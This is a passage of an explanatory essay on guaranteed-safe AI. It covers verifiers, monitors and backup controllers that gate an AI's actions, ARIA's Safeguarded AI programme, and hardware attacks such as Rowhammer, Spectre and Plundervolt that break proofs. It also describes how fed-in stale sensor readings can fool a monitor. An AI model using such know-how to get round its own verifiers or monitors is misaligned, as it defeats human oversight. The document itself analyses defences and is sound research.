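Attackers do not follow such patterns. Suppose that an attacker will certainly strike once during the billion steps, at a step chosen at random. Before the start, the probability of a strike at any particular step is one in a billion. The plant has no chance of escaping, but using this probability as ε would give it at least a 37 per cent chance. This is an error because ε must bound the probability of an error at each step *given that none has happened yet*, which rises as the remaining steps run out and reaches 1 at the last step. An engineer who knows only the probability for each step as seen from the start can conclude only that the chance of escaping is at least 1 − nε, which in this case is zero.

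A real attacker would also choose a harmful moment, such as when the reactor is already hot, so the bound would no longer be pessimistic. Once somebody finds a reliable way to disturb a certain processor, ε for every plant that uses that processor depends mainly on whether that person carries out the attack.

A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by treating an attacker the way the authors propose to treat human behaviour generally, as a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. For example, the world model might allow an attacker to flip any one bit each second, and the verifier would have to show that the reactor stays cool whichever bits the attacker picks. The designer then doesn't need to guess the attacker's choices, but the limit of one bit still has to be justified, and ε becomes the probability that an attacker can exceed it.

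### Monitors and backup controllers

Because the world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI while it runs and disabling it at any sign that the model is inaccurate. A driverless car cannot safely switch off in traffic, so it would also need a trustworthy backup system that brings it to a safe state. In their example, the backup has a more limited specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the road.

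The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, describes a more precise arrangement for the research programme that he then directed. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls it a black-box simplex architecture. In the chemical plant it would work like this:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as reducing the flow of coolant.
2. A fast verifier checks whether, after that action, the backup controller would still very likely be able to bring the reactor to a safe state.
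3. If so, the action goes ahead.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. It can still recover, because the previous check established that it could.

The overall proof is by induction. The plant starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and every permitted action leads to another such state.

In this arrangement, the GPU running the AI is outside the trusted computing base if its only connection to the coolant valves is through the verifier. The GPU can make any error, or even be under an attacker's control, because the verifier checks whatever it proposes. This helps a great deal, because a GPU is far more complex than a simple controller. The guarantee still depends on the thermometers, the processor that runs the verifier, the clock that enforces the deadline, the switch, the backup controller and the valves. The verifier and backup also need their own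 processor, or a single fault could corrupt both the AI's decision and the check.

Both monitoring and the simplex arrangement depend on sensors. If an attacker feeds the plant yesterday's temperature readings, the monitor detects no problem and the verifier approves actions based on a temperature lower than the reactor's real one. Other failures, such as a chip leaking a secret key through its power consumption, do not appear in sensor readings. In the data centre, even a breach that the monitor detects may be irreversible, because once someone has copied a customer's data, the backup has no safe state to return to.

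Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest authorising an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop. Shorter periods make the proofs easier and improve the bound for each period. With ε at one in a billion, the bound for a period of a million steps is 0.999, but over a thousand such periods it falls back to 0.37. Renewal therefore reduces the hardware risk only if people use the breaks to address it, for example by inspecting the chips.

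The paper adds that GS AI systems could help create tamperproof hardware for the backups. That may work for later generations, but the first GS AI systems would need backups built from existing hardware.

### Hardware in ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £59 million into this kind of work, according to the page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme's treatment of hardware has changed a good deal since 2024.

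Dalrymple originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only if a proof showed that the risk was low enough. In one example, the AI had to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. He hoped to demonstrate the gatekeeper on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. He used the term "root of trust" for the mathematical models of the world, which teams of people would audit. Hardware engineers usually use the term for a component that the rest of a computer relies on.

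He recognised that the program that actually runs can differ from the verified policy. The plan treats a neural network as a continuous function, but a processor rounds numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which it adds them. As a stretch goal, he wanted software that would turn a neural network into a package with "a high assurance of correctly implementing the exact mathematical function which was verified". The package would deal with these discrepancies, but it would still need a processor that executes its instructions correctly.

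In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to a broader set of tools, with intended uses including "software and hardware verification". It later dropped the planned demonstrations on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but ARIA had since concluded that developers would not keep high-risk AI off the open market, where a gatekeeper would not restrain it unless people put it behind one.

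Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, lists hardware among the things that AI might help verify. Her examples include processors, caches, RTL designs, conformance to an ISA, and firmware checked against models of the hardware it runs on.

ARIA gave its reasons in a call for proposals that month, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Attackers can still exploit any layer below the lowest verified one, so ARIA wants to extend proofs down from source code to compiled programs, then to the ISA and eventually to RTL. It admits that this is not yet feasible "out-of-the-box". Most ISAs are specified only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two processors behave differently. Researchers are also still working out how to describe the memory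 of processors that run several programs at once.

The call is limited to "pure cyber" attacks, ARIA's term for those carried out by sending bits through wires. A footnote excludes compromised supply chains and physical side channels, which ARIA leaves to other defences. A proof that fully met the call's aims could therefore cover every layer down to RTL and still not protect against someone who altered the chip at the factory or measured its power consumption.

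ARIA argues that within these limits, the ways of attacking a system are bounded and can, in principle, be described completely. Rowhammer makes this doubtful. The attacker needs only to send bits, but the errors come from electrical interference between memory cells, and neither an ISA nor an RTL design describes that interference. To rule the attack out, a proof would need to model the memory chip's physical behaviour or assume that its cells do not disturb each other.

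ARIA does not expect the proofs to be enough on their own. In its current call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, it asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", but warns that the trusted computing base "may contain assumptions that fail in deployment". It therefore provides for an independent team of attackers. Projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a system, one for the attackers to try to break it and one to review the results. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million and has been accepting further proposals since September. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications, Ammann (2026) concedes that getting the specifications and assumptions right for a real system remains hard, even if AI speeds up the search for proofs.

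Dalrymple has separately considered a use of hardware closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Dalrymple, 2025), written in a personal capacity, discusses how verification built into AI hardware could protect privacy while building trust and limiting misuse. Ammann's plan raises a difficulty that applies whenever one organisation relies on another's proof. A regulator who receives a valid proof from a company still needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system the company is running.

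## How have hardware faults and leaks broken guarantees proved above them?

Since 2014, researchers have repeatedly bypassed software protections by exploiting the hardware. Few of these protections had machine-checked proofs, but they relied on the same assumptions about hardware as such proofs do. In each case below, the failure came from a false assumption about the hardware, not an error in a proof.

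The cases differ in what would have prevented them:

- A proof that the processor meets its existing specification might have prevented Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors, depending on what the specification said.
- Spectre and Meltdown called for a richer specification that also covers what a processor leaks. A processor could meet the existing one and still be vulnerable.
- Rowhammer and voltage faults called for a model of the device's physics, because they come from electrical effects that neither an ISA nor an RTL design describes.

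Ordinary processor verification compares a circuit with its ISA, so it would have caught at most one of these problems.

### Rowhammer

Anyone who proves a property of a program normally assumes that reading from an address changes nothing and that writing to an address changes only the data stored there. A Rowhammer attack violates both assumptions.

The main memory of most computers, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose charge faster than usual, and their bits can flip.

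*RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) reviews the research on this problem, which Yoongu Kim, Mutlu and colleagues first described in 2014. The 2014 team tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and found errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. A program with no special privileges could cause the errors on Intel and AMD machines. A cell that had flipped once was very likely to flip again, so an attacker can look for a useful cell first and exploit it later, which is impossible with cosmic rays.

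In 2015, researchers at Google's Project Zero used Rowhammer against Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted programs safely. Native Client checked a program's code before running it and accepted only safe instructions. An attacker could flip bits in the code after the check, turning safe instructions into unsafe ones and letting the program escape Native Client's restrictions. Tegmark and Omohundro's compliant GPU, which also checks a program before running it, would have the same weakness.

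Memory makers can refresh rows more often or add error correction, but this costs money, power or speed. Kim and colleagues preferred a cheaper method called PARA. Whenever a program opens a row, the memory also refreshes a neighbouring row with some small probability p, such as 0.001. Suppose that an attacker must open a row n times to flip a bit in its neighbour, and that each opening refreshes that neighbour with probability p. The attacker succeeds only if none of these refreshes happens, and the chance of that is

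*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

This guarantee is sound for anyone who knows n, but n is a physical property of the memory and has fallen as cells have become smaller. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, quote measurements of 139,000 for DDR3 memory and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a later low-power type. With p at 0.001, the attacker's chance is about one in 10⁶⁰ for DDR3 but one in 120 for LPDDR4. Raising p to 0.005 reduces the chance for LPDDR4 to about one in 28 billion. The proof is the same in every case, but somebody has to measure n for each new kind of chip.

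From DDR4 onwards, manufacturers adopted a different defence, which tracks the rows that programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours. It can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have got past it by opening many decoy rows.

A proof about the processor would not have prevented any of this, because the processor sends the memory legitimate requests. Mutlu and Kim list three physical effects that may cause the errors, including electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wires. At least two major manufacturers have confirmed all three as potential causes, but Mutlu and Kim say the causes cannot be established definitively without analysing individual devices in the chips. Omohundro has written that a full solution will probably need a formal model of the memory chip that includes its electromagnetic and material physics.

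### Flipped bits on GPUs

GPUs have the same problem, which matters because a GPU is Tegmark and Omohundro's main example of compliant hardware. People who share a GPU in the cloud rely on it to stop other users from altering their data. Lin and colleagues were the first to cause Rowhammer errors on a discrete graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000. They flipped only eight bits across the four memory banks they attacked, but flipping just the most significant exponent bit of a single weight reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent.

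The researchers had assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on as the main defence. On these cards, ECC seems to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. With it, the GPU is mathematically guaranteed to correct any single wrong bit in the 16 bytes and detect any two. If three or more bits are wrong, the GPU may "correct" the data to a wrong value without detecting the error. ECC works well against random faults, which rarely flip three bits in the same 16 bytes.

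Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier work, though both rates come from only four banks of memory. Their headline figure of a 23,500-fold increase compares the A5000, a more vulnerable card, with the earlier result from the A6000. With ECC off, they found 387 cases across four card models in which two bits flipped in the same 16 bytes, and two cases in which three did.

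When the researchers then turned ECC on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until someone reset it. They also showed that an ordinary user could gain control of the system despite ECC, partly because the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to stop a program after detecting a double error, and the program keeps using the corrupted data in the meantime. A specification could have prohibited that delay, and a proof could have shown that the GPU complied, but bits would still have flipped.

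Lin and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA asked them not to publish until 25 August, when it planned to release a security notice.

Both GPU papers concern cards with GDDR6 memory, which are common in workstations and available in the cloud. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which neither team attacked. HBM is probably not immune, since researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in an older version, HBM2, by opening a row about 20,000 times.

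### Voltage faults

In 2019, researchers used an attack called Plundervolt against Intel's SGX enclaves, which are protected areas of memory meant to keep their contents safe even from the operating system. The attack used a feature of modern processors that lets software adjust the voltage and clock speed to save power. At lower voltages, a processor's signals settle more slowly and may miss the next tick of the clock.

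The enclaves depended on the processor computing correctly at any voltage that software could set. The researchers found that if privileged software lowered the voltage slightly, some multiplications and encryption steps inside an enclave gave wrong results, which they could use to work out secret keys. Intel responded with updates that let a computer's firmware disable the voltage control.

A proof of the processor's RTL design would not have helped, because the design doesn't model voltage and treats every signal as 0 or 1. To rule out the attack, Intel would have needed to know which combinations of voltage and clock speed let the circuits settle in time, and to make the chip reject all others. The rejection logic could be verified, but the list of safe combinations has to come from physics and measurement. Even then, someone with physical access to the machine could change the voltage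 from outside.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In the cases above, the hardware produced a wrong value. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, extract secrets from processors even when every result is correct.

A program that reads from a list should first check that the requested position is within the list. Fast processors guess the result of this check, start reading before it finishes, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. However, discarding the work does not undo its effect on the cache, the small, fast memory near the processor. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives an example of the resulting attack, Spectre, in which the processor wrongly reads a secret beyond the end of the list and uses it to choose the address of a second read. Which data ends up in the cache then depends on the secret. A read from the cache can take a few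 clock cycles and a read from main memory hundreds, so an attacker can learn something about the secret by timing reads. In Meltdown, a program tries to read the kernel's memory, and the processor blocks the attempt only after the secret has affected the cache.

A processor with these flaws can still meet its ISA. Under the definition that Reineke uses for simple processors, two things must be true:

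- Whenever the processor completes an instruction, the registers and memory contain what the ISA requires.
- The registers and memory do not change at any other time.

The state an ISA describes does not include the cache, and the processor never completes the instructions it started by mistake. So someone could have correctly proved that a vulnerable processor met its specification.

Meltdown affects the seL4 kernel, according to CSIRO's *Crisis*, a page from the research group behind seL4. Meltdown does not contradict seL4's proof of confidentiality, because the proof leaves out timing channels, but anyone who relied on the kernel to keep secrets was still exposed.

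At the time, Qian Ge, a doctoral student in the group, was working on a way for seL4 to separate groups of processes so that they could not learn about each other through timing. CSIRO says this kind of separation would have partly protected against Spectre attacks between processes, but not against Meltdown. This makes sense because a Meltdown attacker reads the kernel's memory directly and does not need to influence another process. Operating systems dealt with Meltdown mainly by removing most of the kernel's memory from the address map that ordinary programs use.

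Spectre has been harder to repair, because processors get much of their speed from guessing ahead. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) reports that researchers continue to find new attacks of this type, and that no proposed hardware defence has a verified RTL implementation.

### Contracts for leaks

Computer scientists have responded to Spectre and Meltdown by trying to write the missing specification, called a leakage contract. It adds to the ISA a list of what each instruction may reveal, such as the address of every memory access. The contract doesn't describe the processor's internals, so programmers can write secure code without knowing about caches or speculative execution.

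Reineke illustrates the idea with a processor that takes 32 clock cycles to divide two numbers, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract might allow the divisor of every division to leak. Under this contract, a program that divides a secret number by 7 is secure because only the 7 can leak, whereas a program that divides 7 by a secret number is insecure because the secret could leak.

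To state this exactly, let s be the contents of the registers and memory when a program starts. Let c(s) be everything that the contract allows to leak during the run, and a(s) everything that the attacker observes, such as the clock cycles in which instructions finish. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and s′ and the same initial condition of its caches and other hidden parts,

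*if c(s) = c(s′), then a(s) = a(s′).*

The programmer has to show that c(s) does not depend on the secrets. Then a(s) does not depend on them either, so the attacker learns nothing about them. The programmer needs only the contract to do this, and the hardware designer doesn't need to know which programs people will run.

Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*, were the first to prove that RTL designs of processors satisfy such contracts. One of their designs was Ibex, an open-source 32-bit processor core that is good enough for commercial production. They showed that the timing of Ibex's instructions reveals nothing beyond the following:

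- which instructions the program runs and which way its branches go
- whether the divisor in a division is zero
- whether memory accesses line up with word boundaries.

The proof took a computer about 25 hours. When the researchers added a very small cache, the strongest contract they could prove allowed the full address of each memory access to leak.

The result has a narrow scope. Ibex has a short pipeline, and the version the researchers verified in 25 hours has no cache. They assumed that it correctly implements its ISA, which needs a separate proof. They also assumed that the program runs only unprivileged instructions and that no interrupts or exceptions occur. The assumption about exceptions is important because a Meltdown attack begins with a forbidden read, which normally causes an exception.

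Lau and colleagues remove some of these limits. For a small four-stage processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts, they proved both that it computes correctly and that its timing leaks only what the contract allows. They began with a contract of the kind cryptographers commonly use, but could not complete the proof because certain instructions change where the processor jumps when an interrupt arrives. The values these instructions write can therefore affect what an observer sees. They completed the proof after adding these values to the list of permitted leaks. An earlier project that had verified software against a similar contract had overlooked the problem. Leakage contracts can contain mistakes, as other specifications can, and trying to prove that a circuit satisfies one is a good way to find them.

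They also proved that a compiled program for the Salsa20 cipher leaks none of its secrets through timing on this processor. The proof assumes rather than proves how the memory system behaves, and it doesn't cover power consumption or physical attacks.

Nobody has yet proved a contract for a large commercial processor. Reineke writes that these designs are secret, so outsiders cannot examine them, and that they are probably too complex for even their manufacturers to verify with current methods. Intel and Arm now offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. But their ISAs still allow timing to vary because of the processor's guesses, and how to write these promises as a precise contract is an open question. Researchers also run test programs on finished chips to look for violations, and have found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD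 processors this way.

A contract also cannot make a flawed processor secure. A chip vulnerable to Meltdown satisfies only a contract that allows the kernel's memory to leak, and a kernel can't keep secrets under such a contract. But the contract would let a buyer see this before buying the chip.

### Sinkclose

Firmware on AMD processors handles low-level tasks in System Management Mode (SMM), which is more privileged than the operating system's kernel. A lock is supposed to stop software from changing SMM's settings. In August 2024, AMD disclosed a flaw that researchers at the security company IOActive had found and named Sinkclose. According to GCVE's *CVE-2023-31315* (2024), a vulnerability database entry, a malicious program with kernel-level access could change the settings while the lock was on. CERT-EU's *Vulnerabilities in AMD CPUs* (2024) warned that attackers could use the flaw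 to install lasting and nearly undetectable malware.

TechSpot reports that the flaw affected every processor AMD had released since 2006, and Dark Reading puts the number of devices in the hundreds of millions. The IOActive researchers called it "unpatchable", but AMD issued updates to the processors' internal code. The updates at first covered only some of its recent models, and AMD extended them to older Ryzen processors after complaints.

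The day after news of Sinkclose broke, Omohundro cited it in an online discussion as an argument for provable hardware. He quoted a warning that the owner of an infected computer would basically have to throw it away, and said such a flaw was unlikely to be acceptable in a world of powerful attackers with AI. Sinkclose is a better argument for verifying processors than Rowhammer is, because it seems to be a design mistake rather than an effect of physics.

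An attacker needs kernel-level access to exploit the flaw, and a verified kernel such as seL4 should deny that access to ordinary programs. This protects a company from its users. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, however, the machine's owners may be the ones trying to break the rules. A verified kernel does not protect a regulator from them, because they can install a different kernel unless the hardware stops them.

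It is less clear that a proof of compliance with AMD's existing specification would have caught the flaw. The Pentium's 1994 division bug is an easy case, because the chip gave wrong answers to divisions, so nobody could have proved that it met its specification. Sinkclose is harder to classify. Wiz's *CVE-2023-31315* attributes it to TClose, a feature that AMD kept for compatibility with an older method of managing memory. If the specification rules out any change to the SMM settings while the lock is on, the chips violated it, and an attempt to prove compliance would have failed. But if it only describes what each register does, including the old feature, the chips may have complied with it.

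In the second case, the mistake is in the specification. To find it, someone would have to write down the lock's purpose, which is to ensure that no sequence of instructions can change the SMM settings while the lock is on, and try to prove this from the description of the registers. They would have to think of this property before an attacker does, but they would not need new physics or a theory of leaks.

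## How far down have machine-checked proofs reached?

For a few small processors, machine-checked proofs reach down to the RTL design, and for one chip manufactured in 1991 they reach the netlist. The best-known later projects stop at RTL or above, but they verify the processor together with much more realistic software, including a compiler and a proof checker. Such proofs rule out design errors like the Pentium's division bug but not Rowhammer, and most ignore timing.

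### From a Pascal-like language to logic gates

The first microprocessor that anyone verified at gate level was probably the FM8501, a 16-bit design with eight registers, which Hunt (1985), in *FM8501*, described in a doctoral thesis at the University of Texas. Bevier, Hunt and colleagues (1989), in *Special Issue on System Verification*, then reported a whole stack of verified parts from Computational Logic, a research company in Austin. It consisted of:

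- a gate-level design for a 32-bit processor, the FM8502
- an assembler and loader for a language called Piton
- a compiler for a small language related to Pascal
- a simple operating system kernel.

The team checked all the proofs with one theorem prover, Nqthm. A programmer could compile a program written in the Pascal-like language and run it on the simulated gates, with a proof that it would behave as the language's definition requires.

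Nobody could manufacture the FM8502, however, because its design did not suit commercial fabrication tools. For example, some gates had to drive unrealistically many others. The proof did not reveal this because it treated each gate as a Boolean function, whose output can feed any number of others.

For the next processor, the FM9001, Warren Hunt and Bishop Brock defined their own formal language for netlists, with a program that decided which netlists were acceptable. Whenever tools from the manufacturer, LSI Logic, rejected a circuit, Hunt and Brock tightened the program to exclude the problem. It eventually checked how many gates each gate drives, some timing properties and LSI Logic's rules for names. They handed over the design at the end of July 1991 and received chips about six weeks later.

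Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann (1994), in *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof*, give the main theorem. Let s be the contents of the registers, flags and memory. Let ISA(s, n) be the contents after n instructions, according to the instruction set, and Gates(s, c) the contents after simulating the netlist for c clock cycles. Then for every s and every n there is a c such that

*ISA(s, n) = Gates(s, c),*

provided that nobody uses the chip's hold, reset or test inputs during those cycles. The two counts differ because one instruction takes several clock cycles. Further proofs show that a suitable sequence of inputs resets the chip to a state in which the theorem applies.

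The FM9001 has sixteen 32-bit registers and four flags, and its instructions cover 15 arithmetic operations, but its proof took at least six million elementary steps, and the prover tried more than nineteen million to find them. Understanding what the theorem means requires reading about 1,100 lines of definitions, or nearly 10,000 including the netlist and the definition of the netlist language.

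The trusted computing base includes Nqthm, the translation of the netlist into LSI Logic's format, and the company's tools and factory. Brock and colleagues concede that "any physical flaws could invalidate everything". They tested the chips for over two years without finding a flaw. A verified program for the game of Nim also worked on the chip the first time, although nobody had conventionally tested the program or its compiler.

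The team's own utilities generated much of the input to Nqthm, and a faulty utility could have redefined the command for proving a lemma so that it always succeeded. To guard against this, they also produced a single file that anyone could check without the utilities.

The condition about test inputs is harmless in normal use but matters against an attacker. To make the chips testable, the designers connected nearly all the storage elements outside the register file in a chain that test equipment can reach. The theorem does not cover what the chip does when someone uses the test inputs, so a compliant chip would need a separate argument that nobody can reach them.

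### The Viper dispute

Promoters of Viper, a British military microprocessor, had advertised it as proven, but Avra Cohn knew of no formal proof of it at the level the FM9001 proof reached. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed Viper, sued the Ministry of Defence, claiming among other things that the ministry had misrepresented the proof. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof of a chip.

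Cohn's two limits also apply to the FM9001. Nobody can prove that LSI Logic's factory made what the netlist shows, or that the instruction set is what users need. But the gap between theorem and chip was much narrower than Viper's, and the people who did the proof described that gap themselves. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) conclude from Viper that anyone who calls a processor verified must specify what they have proved and down to which level.

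### A compiler on a verified processor

Lööw and colleagues joined a processor called Silver to the verified compiler for CakeML, a version of the functional programming language ML. One of their examples is a program that counts words. They proved that the Verilog design of Silver, when running this program, will eventually halt and stay halted after printing the correct word count. If the program runs out of memory, it may print only the beginning of the answer. The proof assumes that memory starts out containing the compiled program, the code for reading and writing, and a text of at most about five megabytes. It also assumes that the memory chip and the other devices around the processor behave as modelled.

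The proof stops at Verilog, one layer above the FM9001's netlist. This was still an advance, because chip designers use Verilog, and earlier projects had relied on unverified tools to produce it. Verisoft, a German project of the 2000s, had a far more sophisticated processor called VAMP, which could execute instructions out of order. But the tool that translated VAMP's verified design into Verilog was unverified.

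Below Silver's Verilog, one has to trust several things:

- The formal model of Verilog agrees with the commercial tool that turns the design into hardware, and that tool has no relevant bugs.
- The memory works, and so does the FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.
- Some unverified Verilog correctly connects Silver to its surroundings.
- A Python script correctly loads the memory and handles the output. It runs under Linux on an ordinary Arm processor next to Silver.

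The last item would be hard to justify in a finished product, but Lööw and colleagues chose it for convenience and say that simpler hardware could replace it.

Silver is slow. It has no pipeline, so it finishes each instruction before starting the next. Compiling a one-line program takes about four hours on Silver, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

The team also ran a verified proof checker on Silver. This comes close to what Tegmark and Omohundro most need, which is hardware that can be relied on to check proofs. But Silver meets only their demand for correctness, because its design doesn't make other programs wait for the checker's approval.

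### How two proofs become one

The compiler proof and the processor proof can be combined because both use the same definition of Silver's instruction set. The definition is a function called Next, which takes the contents of memory and registers and returns their contents after one instruction.

One of Silver's instructions loads a constant into a register. The instruction has 23 bits for the constant and a flag for making it negative. The Next function reads the 23 bits as an unsigned number v, puts v or −v into the register depending on the flag, and moves on to the following instruction.

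Suppose the compiler's author had mistaken the 23 bits for a signed number. To load −1, the compiler would produce 23 ones, which Silver treats as 8,388,607. In ordinary engineering, the mistake would go unnoticed unless a test revealed it. Here the author must prove that Next leaves −1 in the register, and the proof fails because Next leaves 8,388,607. The circuit's designer must likewise prove that the circuit does what Next does. If both proofs succeed, the compiler and the circuit must treat 23 ones as the same number.

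For whole programs, the compiler theorem works like this. Let B be everything that the source program might do, according to the definition of CakeML. If B contains no failures, the compiler accepts the program, and someone has properly installed the machine code, then

*everything the machine code can do is in B, except that it may stop early if memory runs out.*

"Properly installed" stands for five conditions:

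1. Certain registers contain the location of the memory that the program may use.
2. The program's fixed data is where the program expects it.
3. The machine code is in memory, and the processor is about to execute its first instruction.
4. The code and data do not overlap, and certain addresses fall on word boundaries.
5. When the program calls outside code, for example to read input, that code does what the model predicts and returns safely.

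Before Silver, users of CakeML had to assume all five. The last was the hardest to justify, because it normally covers an entire operating system. Lööw and colleagues wrote the outside code themselves in Silver's machine language and proved, using Next, that each piece does what the compiler theorem requires. They also proved that a short startup routine sets the registers correctly. The only remaining assumption is that the code and input are in memory at the start.

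The processor theorem then replaces Next with the circuit. For every number of instructions k, there is a number of clock cycles m such that

*the circuit after m cycles = the result of applying Next k times,*

where the equality covers everything that the instruction set describes. This compares the two only at certain moments, and in principle the circuit could still disturb the output between them. The team therefore needed an extra proof that nothing visible changes in any clock cycle after the program has ended.

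Joining the proofs exposed two problems in the compiler theorem, which had already passed the proof checker. Part of the fourth condition, about word boundaries, was inconsistent, so no computer could meet it. The theorem was still correct, because "if P, then Q" is true for any Q when P is impossible, but as stated it didn't apply to any real computer. The second problem appeared when programs failed on Silver because the memory layout was slightly wrong. The theorem had allowed these failures because the compiler treated a failed startup check as running out of memory. Lööw and colleagues corrected both problems.

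Once the proofs are joined, Next no longer appears in the final theorem. Even if its designers had given an instruction a bizarre meaning, the compiler proof would have covered it and the word count would still be right. We then have to trust only the top and bottom of the stack and the proof checker. Erbsen's *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* adopts the general principle of verifying both sides of every interface, then stating the final theorem without mentioning the interface. It does this because specifying one component correctly in isolation is very hard, and proving two neighbouring components separately does not rule out bugs in how they interact.

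Some small processors lack certain instructions and call a software handler to imitate them. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala point out in *Verifying Software Emulation of an Unsupported Hardware Instruction* that such a handler must not destroy any of the interrupted program's data. A proof about a program that uses the missing instruction therefore depends on the handler as well as the chip.

### Light bulbs, servers and secret keys

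Silver's instruction set is new, and its programs read input that someone has placed in memory beforehand. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) write in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* that all earlier projects that joined such proofs had made similar simplifications. Their team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) verified a more realistic system, a controller that switches a light bulb in response to network messages. Its processor has a four-stage pipeline and uses RISC-V, a standard instruction set. One proof in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor.

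The processor's developers and the compiler's developers had each written a separate definition of RISC-V, so the proof also had to show that the two definitions match. The lowest layer the proof covers is a hardware description inside Coq. To run the processor on an FPGA, engineers must translate this description into another language and then into Verilog, and they have to trust both translations.

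A later MIT project covered more software but no processor. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verifies a server that changes one bit of its state when it receives a properly authenticated message over a network, much like the imagined chemical plant controller, which opens a valve only on a signed order. The researchers proved that all the software on the machine works together correctly, although they had written its parts in different languages and verified them with different tools. The only part of those tools a reader has to trust is the small kernel of Coq that checks proofs. The theorem concerns only machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, and it includes a fixed limit on memory use. The proof stops at machine code, so the definition of RISC-V is once again an assumption.

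None of these theorems limits what a system leaks through timing. Two other MIT frameworks, Knox and Parfait, limit such leaks for hardware security modules, which are small devices that keep a secret key and use it on request. A Knox proof relates a simple specification of commands and replies to the signals on the device's wires in every clock cycle. The prover constructs an emulator that has no access to the secret and can only send commands to the specification and receive its replies. If the emulator can reproduce the signals exactly, including their timing, an attacker who watches the wires learns nothing beyond what the replies reveal.

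Parfait divides such a proof into layers, so developers can verify the software and the circuit by different methods. One of its examples is a certificate-signing device built around the Ibex processor. The proof is stronger than a leakage contract in that it covers the finished device and its program together, but developers have to repeat it for every new program. Both frameworks extend only down to the digital circuit and don't cover power consumption or tampering.

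### Proofs written with AI

Most of these projects took several people several years. Applying the method to larger systems requires making proofs less work, and AI has begun to do so for software.

Tegmark reports that AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets a specification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The lower success rates already mentioned were for vericoding, a harder task in which the AI must also write the program. His group is also applying the approach to the messaging app Signal, but all of this work concerns software.

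In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) went further towards the hardware. With extensive help from AI agents, they verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days, including the time spent developing the method. Klein and colleagues needed about 20 person-years for the original seL4 proof, which covered a kernel of similar size, though much of that effort went into research and tools that others could reuse.

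The xv6 theorem implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages. The proof covers the compiled kernel, the shell and the other programs involved, and it allows for eight processor cores, interrupts and power cuts at any moment. Because the proof starts from the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

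The theorem also covers several things that seL4's proof assumes to be correct, including the boot code, the assembly code, and the handling of the TLB and direct memory access. But it holds only relative to a model of the computer. The model of each core comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote the models of the shared memory and devices themselves. Their models assume that all cores see writes in a consistent order, so the theorem does not apply to a chip that reorders writes more freely.

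The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system will ever print anything, although Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator and saw that it does respond. The theorem doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets, either.

The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or more than 180 lines for each of the kernel's 8,725 machine instructions. Rocq checks the proof, so no person needs to read it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

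They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the RISC-V model. The bug in the model matters more for hardware because the model is the lowest layer of the proof, so an error there would have undermined everything above it. The proof effort exposed this error, but it is not guaranteed to expose all of them. A proof that a real processor satisfies the model would remove the model from the trusted base, as Lööw and colleagues did with Next.

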